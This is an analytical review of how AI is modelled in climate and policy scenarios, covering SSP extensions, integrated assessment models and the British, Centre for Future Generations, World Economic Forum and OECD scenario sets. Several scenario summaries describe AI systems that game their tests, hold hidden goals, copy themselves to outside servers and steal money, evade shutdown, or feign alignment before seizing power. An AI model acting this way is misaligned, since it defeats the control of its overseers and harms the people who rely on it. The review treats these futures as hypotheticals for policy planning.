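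They also varied how people respond to prices and incomes. Different price responses changed electricity use by no more than 5 percent. But when they assumed that each 1 percent rise in income increases demand for AI by 3.5 percent instead of 2.5 percent, electricity use at mid-century rose by about 150 percent. In this model, a price on electricity would do little to restrain AI, and the results depend heavily on the income projections.

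### Varying AI separately

Electricity for data centres is only part of AI's effect on emissions. AI could also make solar power cheaper, make oil easier to extract, or put many more self-driving cars on the roads. In *Will AI accelerate or delay the race to net-zero emissions?* (2024), Luers, Koomey and colleagues called on researchers to explore such effects with scenarios.

*Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* (2026) is the most direct response. The researchers consulted 17 experts from universities, technology companies and other organisations, and 12 of them took part in workshops and surveys that produced low, median and high values for ten quantities in 2030 or 2040. The researchers then combined three drivers (the growth of AI, climate policy and AI policy) into four scenarios and ran them through an integrated assessment model. These are some of the assumptions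 for 2040:

| | AI Race | AI Flop | Climate-misaligned AI | Climate-aligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's electricity use, as a share of all electricity used in 2024 | 26.9% | 3.2% | 26.9% | 3.2% |
| Efficiency of fossil fuel extraction | +55.3% | +5.2% | +11.0% | +5.2% |
| Cost of renewable energy | −40.2% | −1.7% | −1.7% | −40.2% |
| Demand for passenger transport | +80.7% | No change | +80.7% | −16.3% |
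| Where AI gets its electricity | 55% grid, 35% own renewables and nuclear, 10% own fossil fuels | Grid | 55% grid, 45% own fossil fuels | Own renewables |

Across the scenarios, cumulative carbon dioxide emissions to 2040 range from 11 percent above a baseline without AI to 1.4 percent below it. The largest increase is much bigger than the largest decrease, even though the climate-aligned scenario rests on assumptions favorable to AI. It combines the largest cut in the cost of renewables with the electricity use of the scenario in which AI flops.

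The experts also expect far more electricity use than the extension produces. Their median for AI alone is 3,224 TWh in 2040, above Fan and colleagues' central SSP2 figure for all data centres in 2050. Their high value, 8,311 TWh, is above Fan and colleagues' entire range. These figures are the judgements of a dozen people, some of whom work in the technology industry. Still, a method tied to historical trends leaves out outcomes that informed people consider possible.

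*Digitalisation and AI impacts on energy transitions and climate targets* (Wilson, Krey and colleagues, 2026) keeps SSP2 as the reference and adds four variants. Digital technology helps to cut emissions in two "Enable" variants and hinders cuts in two "Undermine" variants, with a cautious and an extreme version of each. For example, truck freight in Central and Eastern Europe in 2050 is about 17 percent below SSP2 in the extreme Enable variant and 17 percent above it in the extreme Undermine variant. In the extreme Undermine variant, ride-hailing also makes car travel so easy that people abandon buses and trains.

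World electricity supply in 2050 is about twice as large in the extreme Undermine variant as in the extreme Enable one. Wilson and colleagues found that the emissions risks from digital applications in transport and buildings are five times those from data centres and other infrastructure. They also found that uncertainty about digitalisation is about as large as the uncertainty from all the demographic, economic and technological differences in existing climate pathways. Their variants include ordinary digital services as well as AI, so AI's share of these effects is unclear.

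### When AI speeds up the economy

AI's largest effect on emissions may come from making the world richer, which all of these studies leave out or only approximate. Ye, Tol and Wang (August 2026) included this effect in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*. They added a sector that produces AI to DICE, a small integrated assessment model of the world economy and climate, and did not use the SSPs.

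AI affects growth in this model in two ways. It automates tasks, which raises the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and it speeds up innovation:

productivity growth = g + θ × (Y − Y₀) × A^(−β)

Here g is the growth that DICE already assumes, A is the current level of productivity, and Y is the output of the AI sector. Y₀ is the AI output already implicit in DICE, which Ye and colleagues subtract to avoid counting it twice. The constant θ sets how strongly AI speeds up innovation. New ideas become harder to find as productivity rises, so β is positive and the same amount of AI adds less growth.

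Emissions come from two kinds of capital:

emissions = (1 − Ω) × (σ × K + σ_AI × K_AI)

K is ordinary capital and K_AI is AI capital such as data centres. Each dollar of AI capital causes more emissions than a dollar of ordinary capital, so σ_AI is larger than σ. Ω is the share of emissions that AI applications avoid, for instance by running power grids more efficiently. AI also reduces the damage from a given amount of warming, for example through better flood warnings.

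Ye and colleagues ran two cases, one in which AI resembles earlier information and communications technology (ICT) and one in which it resembles the Industrial Revolution. Both assume weak climate policy, with a carbon price that starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5 percent a year.

| In 2100 | No AI | ICT-like AI | Industrial Revolution-like AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person, a year | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
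| Annual emissions, billion tonnes of CO₂ | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Warming | 3.4°C | 3.5°C | 4.2°C |

Average income in SSP5, the fastest-growing pathway, grows by about 3 percent a year from 2010 to 2100, with growth slowing over time. In the Industrial Revolution case, growth is still rising when it reaches 4.1 percent.

In the ICT-like case, economic growth adds 12.8 billion tonnes of emissions in 2100 and computing adds 9.9 billion. The net increase is 14.4 billion, which implies that AI applications save about 8 billion. Without the growth effect, ICT-like AI would be close to neutral for the climate. This partly explains why other researchers are more optimistic. Researchers at the LSE and the consultancy Systemiq estimated in 2025 that AI in power, transport and food could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, more than data centres would add. Ye and colleagues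 include similar savings, 3 billion tonnes in 2035, but also count the emissions from a larger economy.

The conclusion that AI adds to warming is fairly robust within the model. With weak policy, a richer world in the model mostly burns more fuel. To cancel out its other effects, AI would have to cut the carbon intensity of the whole economy by about 28 percent in the ICT-like case and 90 percent in the Industrial Revolution case. However, the model is pessimistic in one respect, because AI does not lower the cost of deliberate emissions cuts, whereas the expert survey allowed for renewables up to 40 percent cheaper.

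AI can leave the world better off even if it adds to warming. Under weak policy, climate costs cancel about a fifth of AI's economic gains in the ICT-like case and a quarter in the other. An optimal carbon tax reduces those shares to about 4 percent and 1 percent. But the weak-policy result depends heavily on how much damage warming does. Under the higher of two alternative damage estimates, the climate costs of ICT-like AI slightly exceed its gains. MIT Sloan quotes its researcher John Sterman as saying that AI is worsening climate change and could do much more harm if it speeds up growth, but that strong policy could still keep warming below 2°C.

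### An extension or a separate dimension?

An extension gives each pathway one level of AI, so there are still five reference scenarios and studies that use them remain comparable. IIASA's online tool for extensions already lists digital transformation.

The drawback is that AI can only follow the pathway, not change it. SSP3 has slow income growth, so it also has slow digitalisation. No version of SSP3 describes hostile countries racing to build powerful AI, which is roughly the scenario in *AI 2027*.

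A separate AI dimension would let analysts combine SSP3 with fast AI, or SSP1 with slow AI. Crossing three levels of AI with five pathways would make 15 reference scenarios before anyone added a climate target, more than many teams could run. The SSPs leave out new climate policy, so researchers can add it without overlap, but SSP5 already assumes rapid technological progress, and nobody has specified how much of that is AI. Adding an AI boom to SSP5 could therefore count the same growth twice. Ye and colleagues avoided this in DICE by subtracting Y₀, and a shared framework would need a similar adjustment for each pathway.

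The choice between the two approaches affects some of the results above more than others. The range of 5 to 45 percent for the share of people in countries with low digital transformation exists only because Fan and colleagues let digitalisation follow income in each SSP. The same assumption makes SSP5 the highest and SSP3 the lowest in their electricity projections. The range within SSP2, from 770 to 4,300 TWh, depends much less on that assumption. It comes from assumptions about efficiency and demand that could be combined with any pathway, and so in practice form a second dimension.

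The expert study's range of +11 to −1.4 percent holds only if AI is separate from the pathways, because it measures each scenario against a world without AI. The same is true of the finding that digitalisation matters about as much as everything else in the pathways put together. Whether AI is treated as separate matters most for Ye and colleagues' figure of 0.8°C for Industrial Revolution-like AI, because an extension holds GDP fixed and so rules out the growth that drives the AI investment and much of the extra emissions. Their figure of 0.1°C for ICT-like AI would also shrink in an extension, perhaps to almost nothing.

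## How do scenario builders get from a list of drivers to a few AI futures?

Governments and research institutes have built their own sets of AI futures rather than wait for climate researchers to fit AI into the SSPs. They usually start with a long list of factors that could matter, from chip supply to public trust, and end with four or five scenarios. The steps in between determine which futures readers get to consider. Some of these steps are mechanical, but most require judgement.

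A planner with two drivers can draw a grid. With more than two, the usual method is morphological analysis, which means listing every combination of driver values and removing the contradictory ones. Five drivers with two values each give 32 combinations, and nine give 512. To keep the work manageable, planners check drivers two at a time, since most contradictions already show up in a pair. Nine drivers form 36 pairs, each with four combinations of values, which gives 144 pairs of values to check. Ruling out one of them removes a quarter of the 512 combinations.

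### From 32 combinations to five

Officials wrote the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) quickly in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit. They used desk research, workshops and peer review, and involved more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government. They first listed 27 uncertainties, including whether AI could improve itself, how much computing power would be available and what professional skills British workers would have. They then grouped these into five drivers: capability, ownership and access, safety, level of use, and geopolitical context.

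For each driver, the team wrote down two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. For AI capability, one was gradual improvement, with systems that only answer requests under human supervision, and the other was an early form of AGI that sets its own goals and improves itself. The Office admitted that this was unrealistically binary, but it used the simplification only to narrow down the possible scenarios and restored the detail when it wrote the narratives.

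The team then tested each outcome against every other and removed combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent. Such a check would remove, for example, a future in which every business relies on a weak and unsafe AI. Experts voted on the remaining 13 combinations, looking for a diverse and interesting set, and chose five: "Unpredictable Advanced AI", "AI Disrupts the Workforce", "AI 'Wild West'", "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" and "AI Disappoints".

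The Office's account of its method gives these counts but doesn't list the 19 combinations it removed or the eight that lost the vote, so outsiders can't redo the exercise. The final scores do show some of the choices. On a scale from 1 to 5, none of the five futures scores above 3 for global cooperation, although half of the original 32 combinations had high cooperation. This was partly deliberate, because the Office wanted futures that would challenge policymakers and excluded any that were largely benign.

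### The 2026 revision

In the June 2026 update, the Government Office for Science kept the method and most of the drivers. The main change, made after peer reviewers' comments, was to separate labour displacement from the level of use, so that the scenarios would not confuse how widely people use AI with what it does to their jobs. That made six drivers, each on a five-point scale.

Six drivers with five values each allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. The Office reports no new count or vote. Four of the five futures are revised from 2023. The fifth, "Augmented Growth", is new and gives a better balance of risks and opportunities. It replaced "Unpredictable Advanced AI", whose themes moved into "Take-Off". The 2023 pruning therefore still shapes the current set, with new evidence and scores added.

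| | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are approximate. For example, Slow Burn scores 3 for access in its storyline but 2 in the annex that compares it with its predecessor.

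AI progress slows after 2028 in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, and the two scenarios differ mainly in who has the technology. In Open Frontier, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, nearly match the private ones. Prices stay low, firms give AI more autonomy than in Slow Burn, and countries depend less on American companies, although Chinese systems become standard outside the United States and Europe. Attackers get the same tools, and criminal groups automate hacking campaigns that last for weeks. A few AI systems also escape their operators' control and evade shutdown. In Slow Burn, defenders generally keep pace with attackers.

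In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI matches the average person at most cognitive tasks and can do most of a remote worker's tasks. In Augmented Growth, people still review the work, deal with clients and set the direction, partly because law and custom favour this and partly because computing power is scarce. Firms mostly use AI to produce more, so unemployment stays stable and wages rise. Allied countries have adopted common safety standards because of earlier accidents, but compliance is patchy.

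In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply most users, and firms hand whole projects to AI. Only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, consumer spending falls, and much of the profit leaves Britain.

In Take-Off, AI becomes superhuman by automating AI research. The American government controls access to the best systems through a partnership with the leading companies, and China has nationalised its own AI sector. The leading system picked up goals during training that its developers do not know about. It already controls critical systems, because governments and companies dismissed the warnings as they raced each other.

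The table also shows that no future combines the highest capability with good security. The 2023 set had one, "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", with a 5 for capability and a 4 for safety, but the Office cut the safety score to 1 when it turned that scenario into Take-Off. The set also has no future in which AI is very capable but few organisations really use it. The Office says it generally assumed that higher capability would bring higher adoption, though it accepts that law, habit or restricted access could prevent this. The lack of a low-adoption future is a serious omission because the set doesn't cover an early AGI that is slow to affect jobs.

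Checking for consistency is also difficult because the Office's notes on how the drivers interact sometimes describe opposing effects. Low cooperation between countries probably makes AI less secure, as rivals cut corners. But insecure AI could also frighten countries into cooperating, as happens in Augmented Growth. In a pairwise check, experts would therefore judge "low security, high cooperation" differently depending on which effect they had in mind and whether they were thinking of 2027 or 2030.

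Departments can change the drivers to suit their own decisions. The Department of Health and Social Care mainly wanted to know how the British health system would deploy and govern advanced AI, so it assumed high capability and kept only the three futures with the most capable AI. It also narrowed the remaining drivers. Global cooperation, for instance, became a question of whether Britain builds its own AI or buys it.

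### Upstream, downstream and core

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built its set of scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. It is more open about its method than the British government is, so outsiders can check much more of that method.

The Centre names the SSPs as one of its models, along with Shell's energy scenarios, a RAND study of military technology and Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 story about AI. It took from the SSPs the pairing of narratives with numbers and the attention to inequality and the capacity to govern. The designers of the SSPs started from outcomes, but the Centre describes the SSPs as starting from a catalogue of drivers, which fits the older SRES scenarios better. Its reference for this is an IPCC chapter from 2001, well before the SSPs existed.

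The team first listed parameters that could change important decisions, such as where billions in AI investment go or what an international agreement should cover. The Centre gives the number as 25, but its published lists contain 22. It then kept those in the right place in the chain of cause and effect. A factor is "upstream" if it matters mainly because it makes some other parameter more or less likely. A global recession is an example, because its main effect would be to cut funding and so delay automated AI research. A factor is "downstream" if it mostly follows from the others. The Centre put job losses here, since they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. Ten factors were upstream and three downstream, which left nine core parameters, each with a definition that makes it true or false:

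- Economically useful agents: AI reliably carries out common office tasks of more than five steps.
- Automated AI research: AI can speed up AI research and development at least threefold.
- Guardrails against misuse: safeguards prevent misuse on a scale such as a million deaths or $100 billion in damage.
- Scalable alignment: developers know how to make AI share their goals even when people can no longer judge its work.
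- Narrow American lead: the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
- Clear front-runner: one developer is at least a year ahead of all competitors.
- Powerful open-weight models: anyone can download a model above a set level of training compute.
- Escalating rivalry: the American and Chinese governments have both launched huge projects to win a decisive advantage through AI.
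- Multilateral safety agreement: at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have agreed binding limits on AI development.

The test is sensible, because a list that includes both causes and their effects would generate many combinations that are really the same future. But its results depend on what the builders care about. Guardrails also change the odds of other parameters, as the Centre points out, since a disaster could prompt either an arms race or a treaty. They stayed on the core list because misuse would be catastrophic in its own right. By the same reasoning, a labour ministry would keep job losses, and the British scenarios support that choice. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability and nearly the same adoption, yet they score 2 and 4 for labour displacement, because displacement also depends on law, custom and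 whether firms use AI to expand or to cut staff.

Some events can be either a cause or an outcome. The Centre's list puts a Chinese move against Taiwan that cuts off chip supplies upstream, because it could set off an arms race. In the finished scenarios, one arms race ends with an invasion of Taiwan.

### Pruning 512 combinations

With nine yes-or-no parameters there are 512 combinations. The Centre published four rules for removing some of them. Applying the rules in turn gives these totals:

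| Rule | What it removes | The Centre's reason | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | No automated research and no scalable alignment | Misaligned AI is less dangerous if AI is less capable | 384 |
| Rivalry | Escalating rivalry without automated research | Governments would probably not race without rapid gains | 320 |
| Open models | Open-weight models without guardrails | The Centre wanted to focus on misuse | 240 |
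| Front-runner | A clear front-runner and a narrow American lead, with no agreement | The two could not both be true | 210 |

The rivalry rule would exclude 128 combinations on its own, but the alignment rule has already removed half of them, so the rivalry rule removes only 64 more. The front-runner rule involves three parameters and removes an eighth of the remaining combinations. This leaves 210 combinations, regardless of the order in which the rules are applied.

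The number is right, but two of the rules do not match the Centre's definitions. The Centre says it left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, because futures with misuse are more useful to policymakers. That means removing combinations that have open-weight models with guardrails, but the printed rule removes those without guardrails, which the Centre said it wanted to keep. The Centre must have followed its explanation rather than the printed rule, because one of its endings, "Decentralised Mayhem", is about hackers who strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. Either version removes a quarter of the combinations, so the mistake doesn't change the total.

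The front-runner rule has a similar problem. The list of parameters defines a narrow American lead as *less* than a year over China, but the explanation of the rule describes it as *at least* a year. The rule makes sense only with the list's definition. If an American company is a year ahead of every competitor, it is also a year ahead of China, so the lead cannot be narrow. An agreement changes this, presumably because an international consortium could then be the front-runner, with American and Chinese companies close together behind it. With the explanation's definition, the rule would remove an ordinary future in which an American company is far ahead of everyone and no treaty exists.

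Even with the definition in the list, the rule removes one consistent future. If a Chinese company led the world by a year, the best American developer would be behind China, and so literally "less than 1 year ahead". The Centre may have thought this too unlikely to include, but it does not say so.

The alignment rule removes futures in which AI research is not automated and alignment is unsolved, so every remaining future without automated AI research has alignment solved. The Centre's reasoning is that whether alignment is solved hardly matters in such a world, so "solved" is best read there as "irrelevant". Taken literally, it would imply that slow progress in AI goes with a solution to one of the field's hardest problems.

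Other unlikely combinations pass all four rules. In 84 of the 210, AI can triple the speed of AI research but cannot reliably complete a six-step office task. In 48, the United States and China are racing for a decisive advantage while bound by the same safety agreement. Neither group is strictly impossible, as governments do, for example, sign agreements and cheat on them. But a rule against the first group alone would have cut the total to 126.

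Yes-or-no values also leave out the order of events. The rivalry rule is based on the assumption that an arms race needs automated research. But in the Centre's own arms race story, Washington starts its secret project in 2026, after an AI system finds unknown flaws in widely used software, and AI agents dramatically speed up research only in late 2027. The combination passes because both parameters are true by the end, even though the story contradicts the assumption behind the rule.

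### From 210 combinations to five stories

The team then used its judgement to group combinations that amounted to much the same story and to decide which stories were essential for policymakers. One was a contest between the United States and China, with automated research, a narrow American lead and no agreement. Of the 210 combinations, 24 fit that description. They differ, for example, in whether alignment is solved and whether open-weight models are available. The team did not separate combinations into different stories when their differences would not change what a government had to decide.

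This produced ten storylines. The Centre says it did not aim for a fixed number but wanted at most ten, so that readers could cope with them. That maximum probably influenced the total more than anything in the 512 combinations did.

Twenty experts from universities, civil society and government then commented. The Centre excluded people with direct ties to the AI industry, unlike the British government, which consulted them. The clearest effect of the comments was on the arms race. The team had assumed that it would lead to war, but some experts thought a long, tense standoff was at least as relevant, so the team wrote both. Several storylines also had the same opening years, and the team merged these until the event that split them. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents the result as five scenarios with two endings each:

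- In "Plateau", developers run short of good training data and AI agents learn to trick their tests instead of mastering tasks. In "A Bright Winter", investors flee but AI stays useful, cheap and widespread. In "Decentralised Mayhem", one last huge training run succeeds, a rival releases a comparable model openly, and hackers remove its safeguards.
- In "Big AI", a few American companies sell capable agents that still need supervision. Europe builds a competitive alternative in "The Agent Economy". In "Silicon Blackmail" it does not, and the companies suspend their services there when Brussels refuses to weaken its rules.
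- In "Diplomacy", an AI agent called Nova copies itself to outside servers in 2027 and steals about $140,000 before anyone stops it. The scare brings governments together. "Licensed Utopia" follows a breakthrough in detecting deceptive AI, which makes a global licensing treaty possible. In "Unstable Pause", safety research lags and both great powers start edging around their agreement.
- In "Arms Race", the United States and China pour resources into secret projects, and China steals American models. It ends with an invasion of Taiwan in "Hot War", or with a nuclear standoff and international inspectors in "Multipolar World".
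- In "Take-off", AI runs its own development and soon most organisations. "The Cognitive Revolution" brings abundance, and people choose to slow down and decide what they want. In "Loss of Control", the systems had only appeared to share human goals, and in 2032 they seize power.

Three of the five splits follow the core parameters. For instance, the two Take-off endings differ in whether alignment works. The other two splits are over whether a war breaks out and whether Europe has its own AI companies, which none of the nine parameters covers. Both questions matter a great deal to the Centre's European readers, which is a good reason to include them, but they came from writing the scenarios, not from the 512 combinations.

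The Centre starts with nine parameters and 512 combinations, but presents its scenarios to readers on two axes, the speed of AI progress and how concentrated AI development is. The result is something close to a two-by-two grid. In *Advanced AI*, the paper version of the study, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that neither axis is precisely defined and that each scenario's position is approximate.

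### Sets that start with two drivers

Others begin with the grid. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026), written with corporate strategy chiefs, crosses the pace of AI advancement (exponential or incremental) with workforce readiness (widespread or limited). Readiness means how many workers have the skills for an economy that runs on AI.

| | Widespread readiness | Limited readiness |
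|---|---|---|
| Exponential AI | Supercharged Progress: many jobs vanish, but new ones grow fast as workers direct teams of AI agents | The Age of Displacement: firms automate faster than people can retrain, and unemployment spikes |
| Incremental AI | Co-Pilot Economy: AI mostly assists people | Stalled Progress: gains are patchy and go to firms and places with AI expertise |

The grid is quick to understand, and it lets AI advance quickly while workers fail to keep up, whereas the British set ties the two together. But every other assumption has to enter through the story written for each scenario. In Supercharged Progress, for example, competition from open-source models keeps AI agents cheap. That is an assumption about access, which both the British set and the Centre treat as a separate driver. The grid doesn't show what would happen if two companies controlled the same breakthroughs.

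Workforce readiness is also an unusual driver because employers and governments largely control it. In Supercharged Progress, it comes from a radical redesign of education and training. If a ministry tested its policies against the Forum's four futures, as British officials do with their own scenarios, it would find that two of them already include a major education policy. This is less of a problem for a company deciding how much to spend on training.

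The World Economic Forum also notes that there is no standard global measure of AI literacy and related skills. It lists eight quantities that should move differently in each future, including unemployment and productivity growth, but the directions it gives are only illustrative. It would therefore be hard to tell in 2030 which future had come about.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, used a different kind of grid for a meeting of its Global Strategy Group in October 2024. One axis of the grid is how much priority the global system of governance gives to safety and responsibility, and the other is how much it gives to inclusion and access. According to the OECD, these aims reflect the main strands of the global debate on AI policy. Achieving both is the ideal scenario and achieving neither is the worst case. The other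 two scenarios each sacrifice one aim for the other.

Unlike the other three sets, this one ranks its futures, which makes it closer to a normative exercise than to the exploratory British set. It has no driver for how quickly AI improves, so it can't help anyone prepare for a slowdown or a take-off. But the participants had come to talk about governance, in what the OECD (2024) describes as a day and a half of informal discussion. Business and trade union representatives and governments from outside the organisation joined the first part. For that kind of discussion, four futures that everyone can remember are probably more useful than ten with year-by-year histories.

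A short list of drivers can also follow a lot of preparation. In its summary of a strategy meeting of the Expert Group on AI Futures, the OECD (2025) reports that the group had weighed more than 100 possible benefits, risks and policy priorities in its first year, and that the group's scenarios were a key input to the meeting.

### Which drivers recur

The sets use different names for similar factors, so the table below groups them. "Upstream" and "downstream" are the Centre's labels for factors it considered and dropped. "Result" means a factor varies between the scenarios without defining them.

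| | Government Office for Science, 2026 | Centre for Future Generations | World Economic Forum | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability and progress | Driver | Driver | Driver | No |
| Concentration and access | Driver | Driver | No | Driver |
| Safety and misuse | Driver | Driver | No | Driver |
| Cooperation and rivalry between countries | Driver | Driver | No | Theme in all four futures |
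| Adoption | Driver | Downstream | Result | No |
| Jobs | Driver | Downstream | Result | Theme in all four futures |
| Workers' skills | No | No | Driver | No |
| Public opinion | Part of adoption | Upstream | No | No |
| Economic crisis | Only in the stories | Upstream | No | No |
| Position of poorer countries | No | No | No | Possibly, under inclusion |

Capability, access and safety each appear as drivers in three of the four sets. This agreement is weaker evidence that they are the right drivers than it seems, because the scenario builders know each other, and people who read the same papers and attend the same workshops tend to worry about the same things. Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, advised the Centre, as did several people from Convergence Analysis. The Centre also joined Convergence Analysis's network of scenario researchers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge advised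 both the Centre and the 2026 British team.

The scenario sets differ more on adoption and jobs. The British government treats both as drivers, while the Centre thinks they mostly follow from the other drivers. They differ partly because they disagree about whether capable AI spreads and replaces workers more or less automatically, and partly because their users have different decisions to make.

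Public opinion is not a separate driver in any of them. The Centre defined a "public backlash" as more than 70 percent of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress, and classed it as upstream because it would mainly make a treaty or a halt in training more likely. Yet public anger is important in its stories, and Diplomacy assumes from the start that it is one of the forces pushing governments to act. The British government includes public sentiment within adoption, but warns that societal trust could be among the most important influences on how far AI spreads. Neither set includes a future in which AI keeps improving rapidly and voters in the leading countries stop it.

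Poorer countries are largely absent from these AI scenarios. The British futures focus on Britain, and the Centre's almost all give Europe a role. The Centre mentions poorer countries only briefly. In Take-off, software companies in less wealthy regions cannot afford the best agents, and in Licensed Utopia, revenue from a tax on AI companies goes to treaty members partly according to their development needs. The OECD's inclusion dimension may cover the gap between countries, though its definition of inclusion is broad. In the SSPs, by contrast, how fast poor countries grow and educate their people is one of the main differences between pathways. A finance ministry in Kenya or Bangladesh using any of these AI sets would have to add that driver itself, much as the British health department rewrote the drivers for hospitals.

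## How are AI capabilities and risks expressed as scenario parameters?

Scenario builders who choose capability as a driver must specify what AI can do in 2030, precisely enough for a reader to tell one future from another. The OECD describes levels of ability, the British government compares AI with people, and the Centre for Future Generations projects quantities such as training compute. Risk is harder to specify because it depends on safeguards, attackers and luck as well as AI's capabilities. Some builders set the level of risk before they write the scenario, and others work it out afterwards.

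### Nine abilities on a five-point scale

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), describes four trajectories for the most capable AI systems, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Hobbs and colleagues score each trajectory on the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, nine scales that AI researchers and psychologists developed to compare AI with human abilities. Each scale runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The scale for metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, covers critical thinking, knowing what one doesn't know, and picking out relevant information.

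| | Late 2024 | 2030: stalls | 2030: slows | 2030: continues | 2030: accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
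| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The written descriptions are easier to picture than the scores:

- If progress stalls, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They handle short, clearly scoped tasks, still make things up, and need detailed prompts and checking.
- If progress slows, AI is a useful assistant that completes well-defined computer tasks taking people hours or days. It reasons like a researcher in mathematics and science, but learns few new skills after its release. Robots mostly stay in places like warehouses and laboratories.
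- If progress continues, AI finishes many digital projects that would take a professional about a month, while people set the direction and limits. It learns on the job to some extent, through large working memories, databases of key facts and frequent retraining.
- If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive work. It pursues broad strategic goals, revises them when circumstances change, and learns continually. Robots do complex work in many industries but still largely lag behind people unless someone built them for the job.

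Hobbs and colleagues pair each trajectory with a precedent. Airliners stopped getting faster around 1960. The discovery of antibiotics slowed once researchers had found the easy ones. The computing power of chips doubled about every two years for five decades, and DNA sequencing became cheaper at an increasing rate.

The four trajectories assume that abilities keep improving at roughly their current relative speeds. Since that may not happen, each trajectory has two variants. In "Digital-Only AI", a variant of continued progress, physical manipulation and robotic intelligence stay at 2 and vision at 3. In "Forgetful AI", memory stays at 3 and holds back problem solving and social skills. Allowing such variants is the main benefit of having nine scales, because a single capability score could not distinguish a future in which AI threatens bookkeepers' jobs from one in which it also threatens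 warehouse workers' jobs.

### Turning the trajectories into hours

Hobbs and colleagues also give task lengths, using METR's measure of how long the tasks that AI completes half the time would take a human expert. These are some of their values for mid-2030:

| | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific reasoning | 1 day | More than 1 month | 1 month | More than 1 month |
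| Software engineering | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | More than 1 month |
| Using a computer | 3 minutes | 3 hours | More than 1 month | More than 1 month |
| Controlling a simulated robot arm | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days | More than 1 month |
| Driving without human intervention | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day | 1 day |

The row for scientific reasoning must contain a mistake, since AI manages longer tasks when progress slows than when it continues.

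If progress stalls, the task length levels off at double its 2025 value. If progress continues, the length keeps doubling at the current rate. If it slows, each doubling takes 30 percent longer than the one before, and if it accelerates, each comes 10 percent faster. The software figures imply a starting length of about 2 hours. If that was the length in October 2025 and the first doubling takes seven months, a steady pace gives 8.1 doublings in the roughly 57 months to mid-2030, for a length of about 565 hours. The slowdown scenario gives 4.7 doublings and a length of about 51 hours.

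Those results match the published 24 days and 2 days only if a day is counted as 24 hours. At 167 working hours a month, 565 hours is more than three months of work, so the software figure is much more ambitious than the month-long projects in the written description.

By the same arithmetic, "more than 1 month" can cover much longer tasks. If the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last, the doubling times add up to 7 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 70 months. The task length would then become infinite in the summer of 2031. By mid-2030 it would be around 130,000 hours, or over 60 years of full-time work. That figure is too large to take literally, so the formula stops being informative before 2030.

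The starting point has also moved. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, and the indicator scores describe systems from late 2024. The Government Office for Science reports a length of 12 hours for software tasks in February 2026, three times what the stalled trajectory allows for 2030. The path of continued progress would have reached 12 hours only in spring 2027. A plateau is still possible, but the stalled trajectory should now start from a higher level.

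Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities. They interviewed nine researchers, mostly professors of computer science or robotics, whose expectations for 2030 mostly fell between slower and continued progress. All nine considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some thought superintelligence was possible by 2030, while others doubted that AI would match people even within decades.

### Comparing AI with people

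The Government Office for Science tries to avoid descriptions that new models would soon make obsolete. Instead, it asks at which cognitive tasks people will keep an advantage. Its three trajectories are:

1. AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks (Slow Burn and Open Frontier).
2. AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks and outperforms them in certain domains (Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy).
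3. AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (Take-Off).

An annex summarises these trajectories so that departments can write narratives of their own without adopting the Office's views on jobs or geopolitics.

Even the lowest trajectory assumes quite advanced AI. In it, AI beats experts in fields where answers are easy to check, such as software engineering and cybersecurity. It performs like a competent human assistant on well-scoped tasks, and teams of AI agents plan, delegate and check each other's work. Skilled people remain better at strategy, negotiation, building relationships and value judgements. AI also speeds up AI research without fully automating it.

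This makes the British numbers incompatible with the OECD's. A capability score of 1 in the British set means AI substantially better than mid-2026 systems. The Office expects capability to keep rising in every scenario, whereas Hobbs and colleagues treat a plateau as plausible. An official who read the British 1 as "no progress" would be planning for a scenario that the British set doesn't include.

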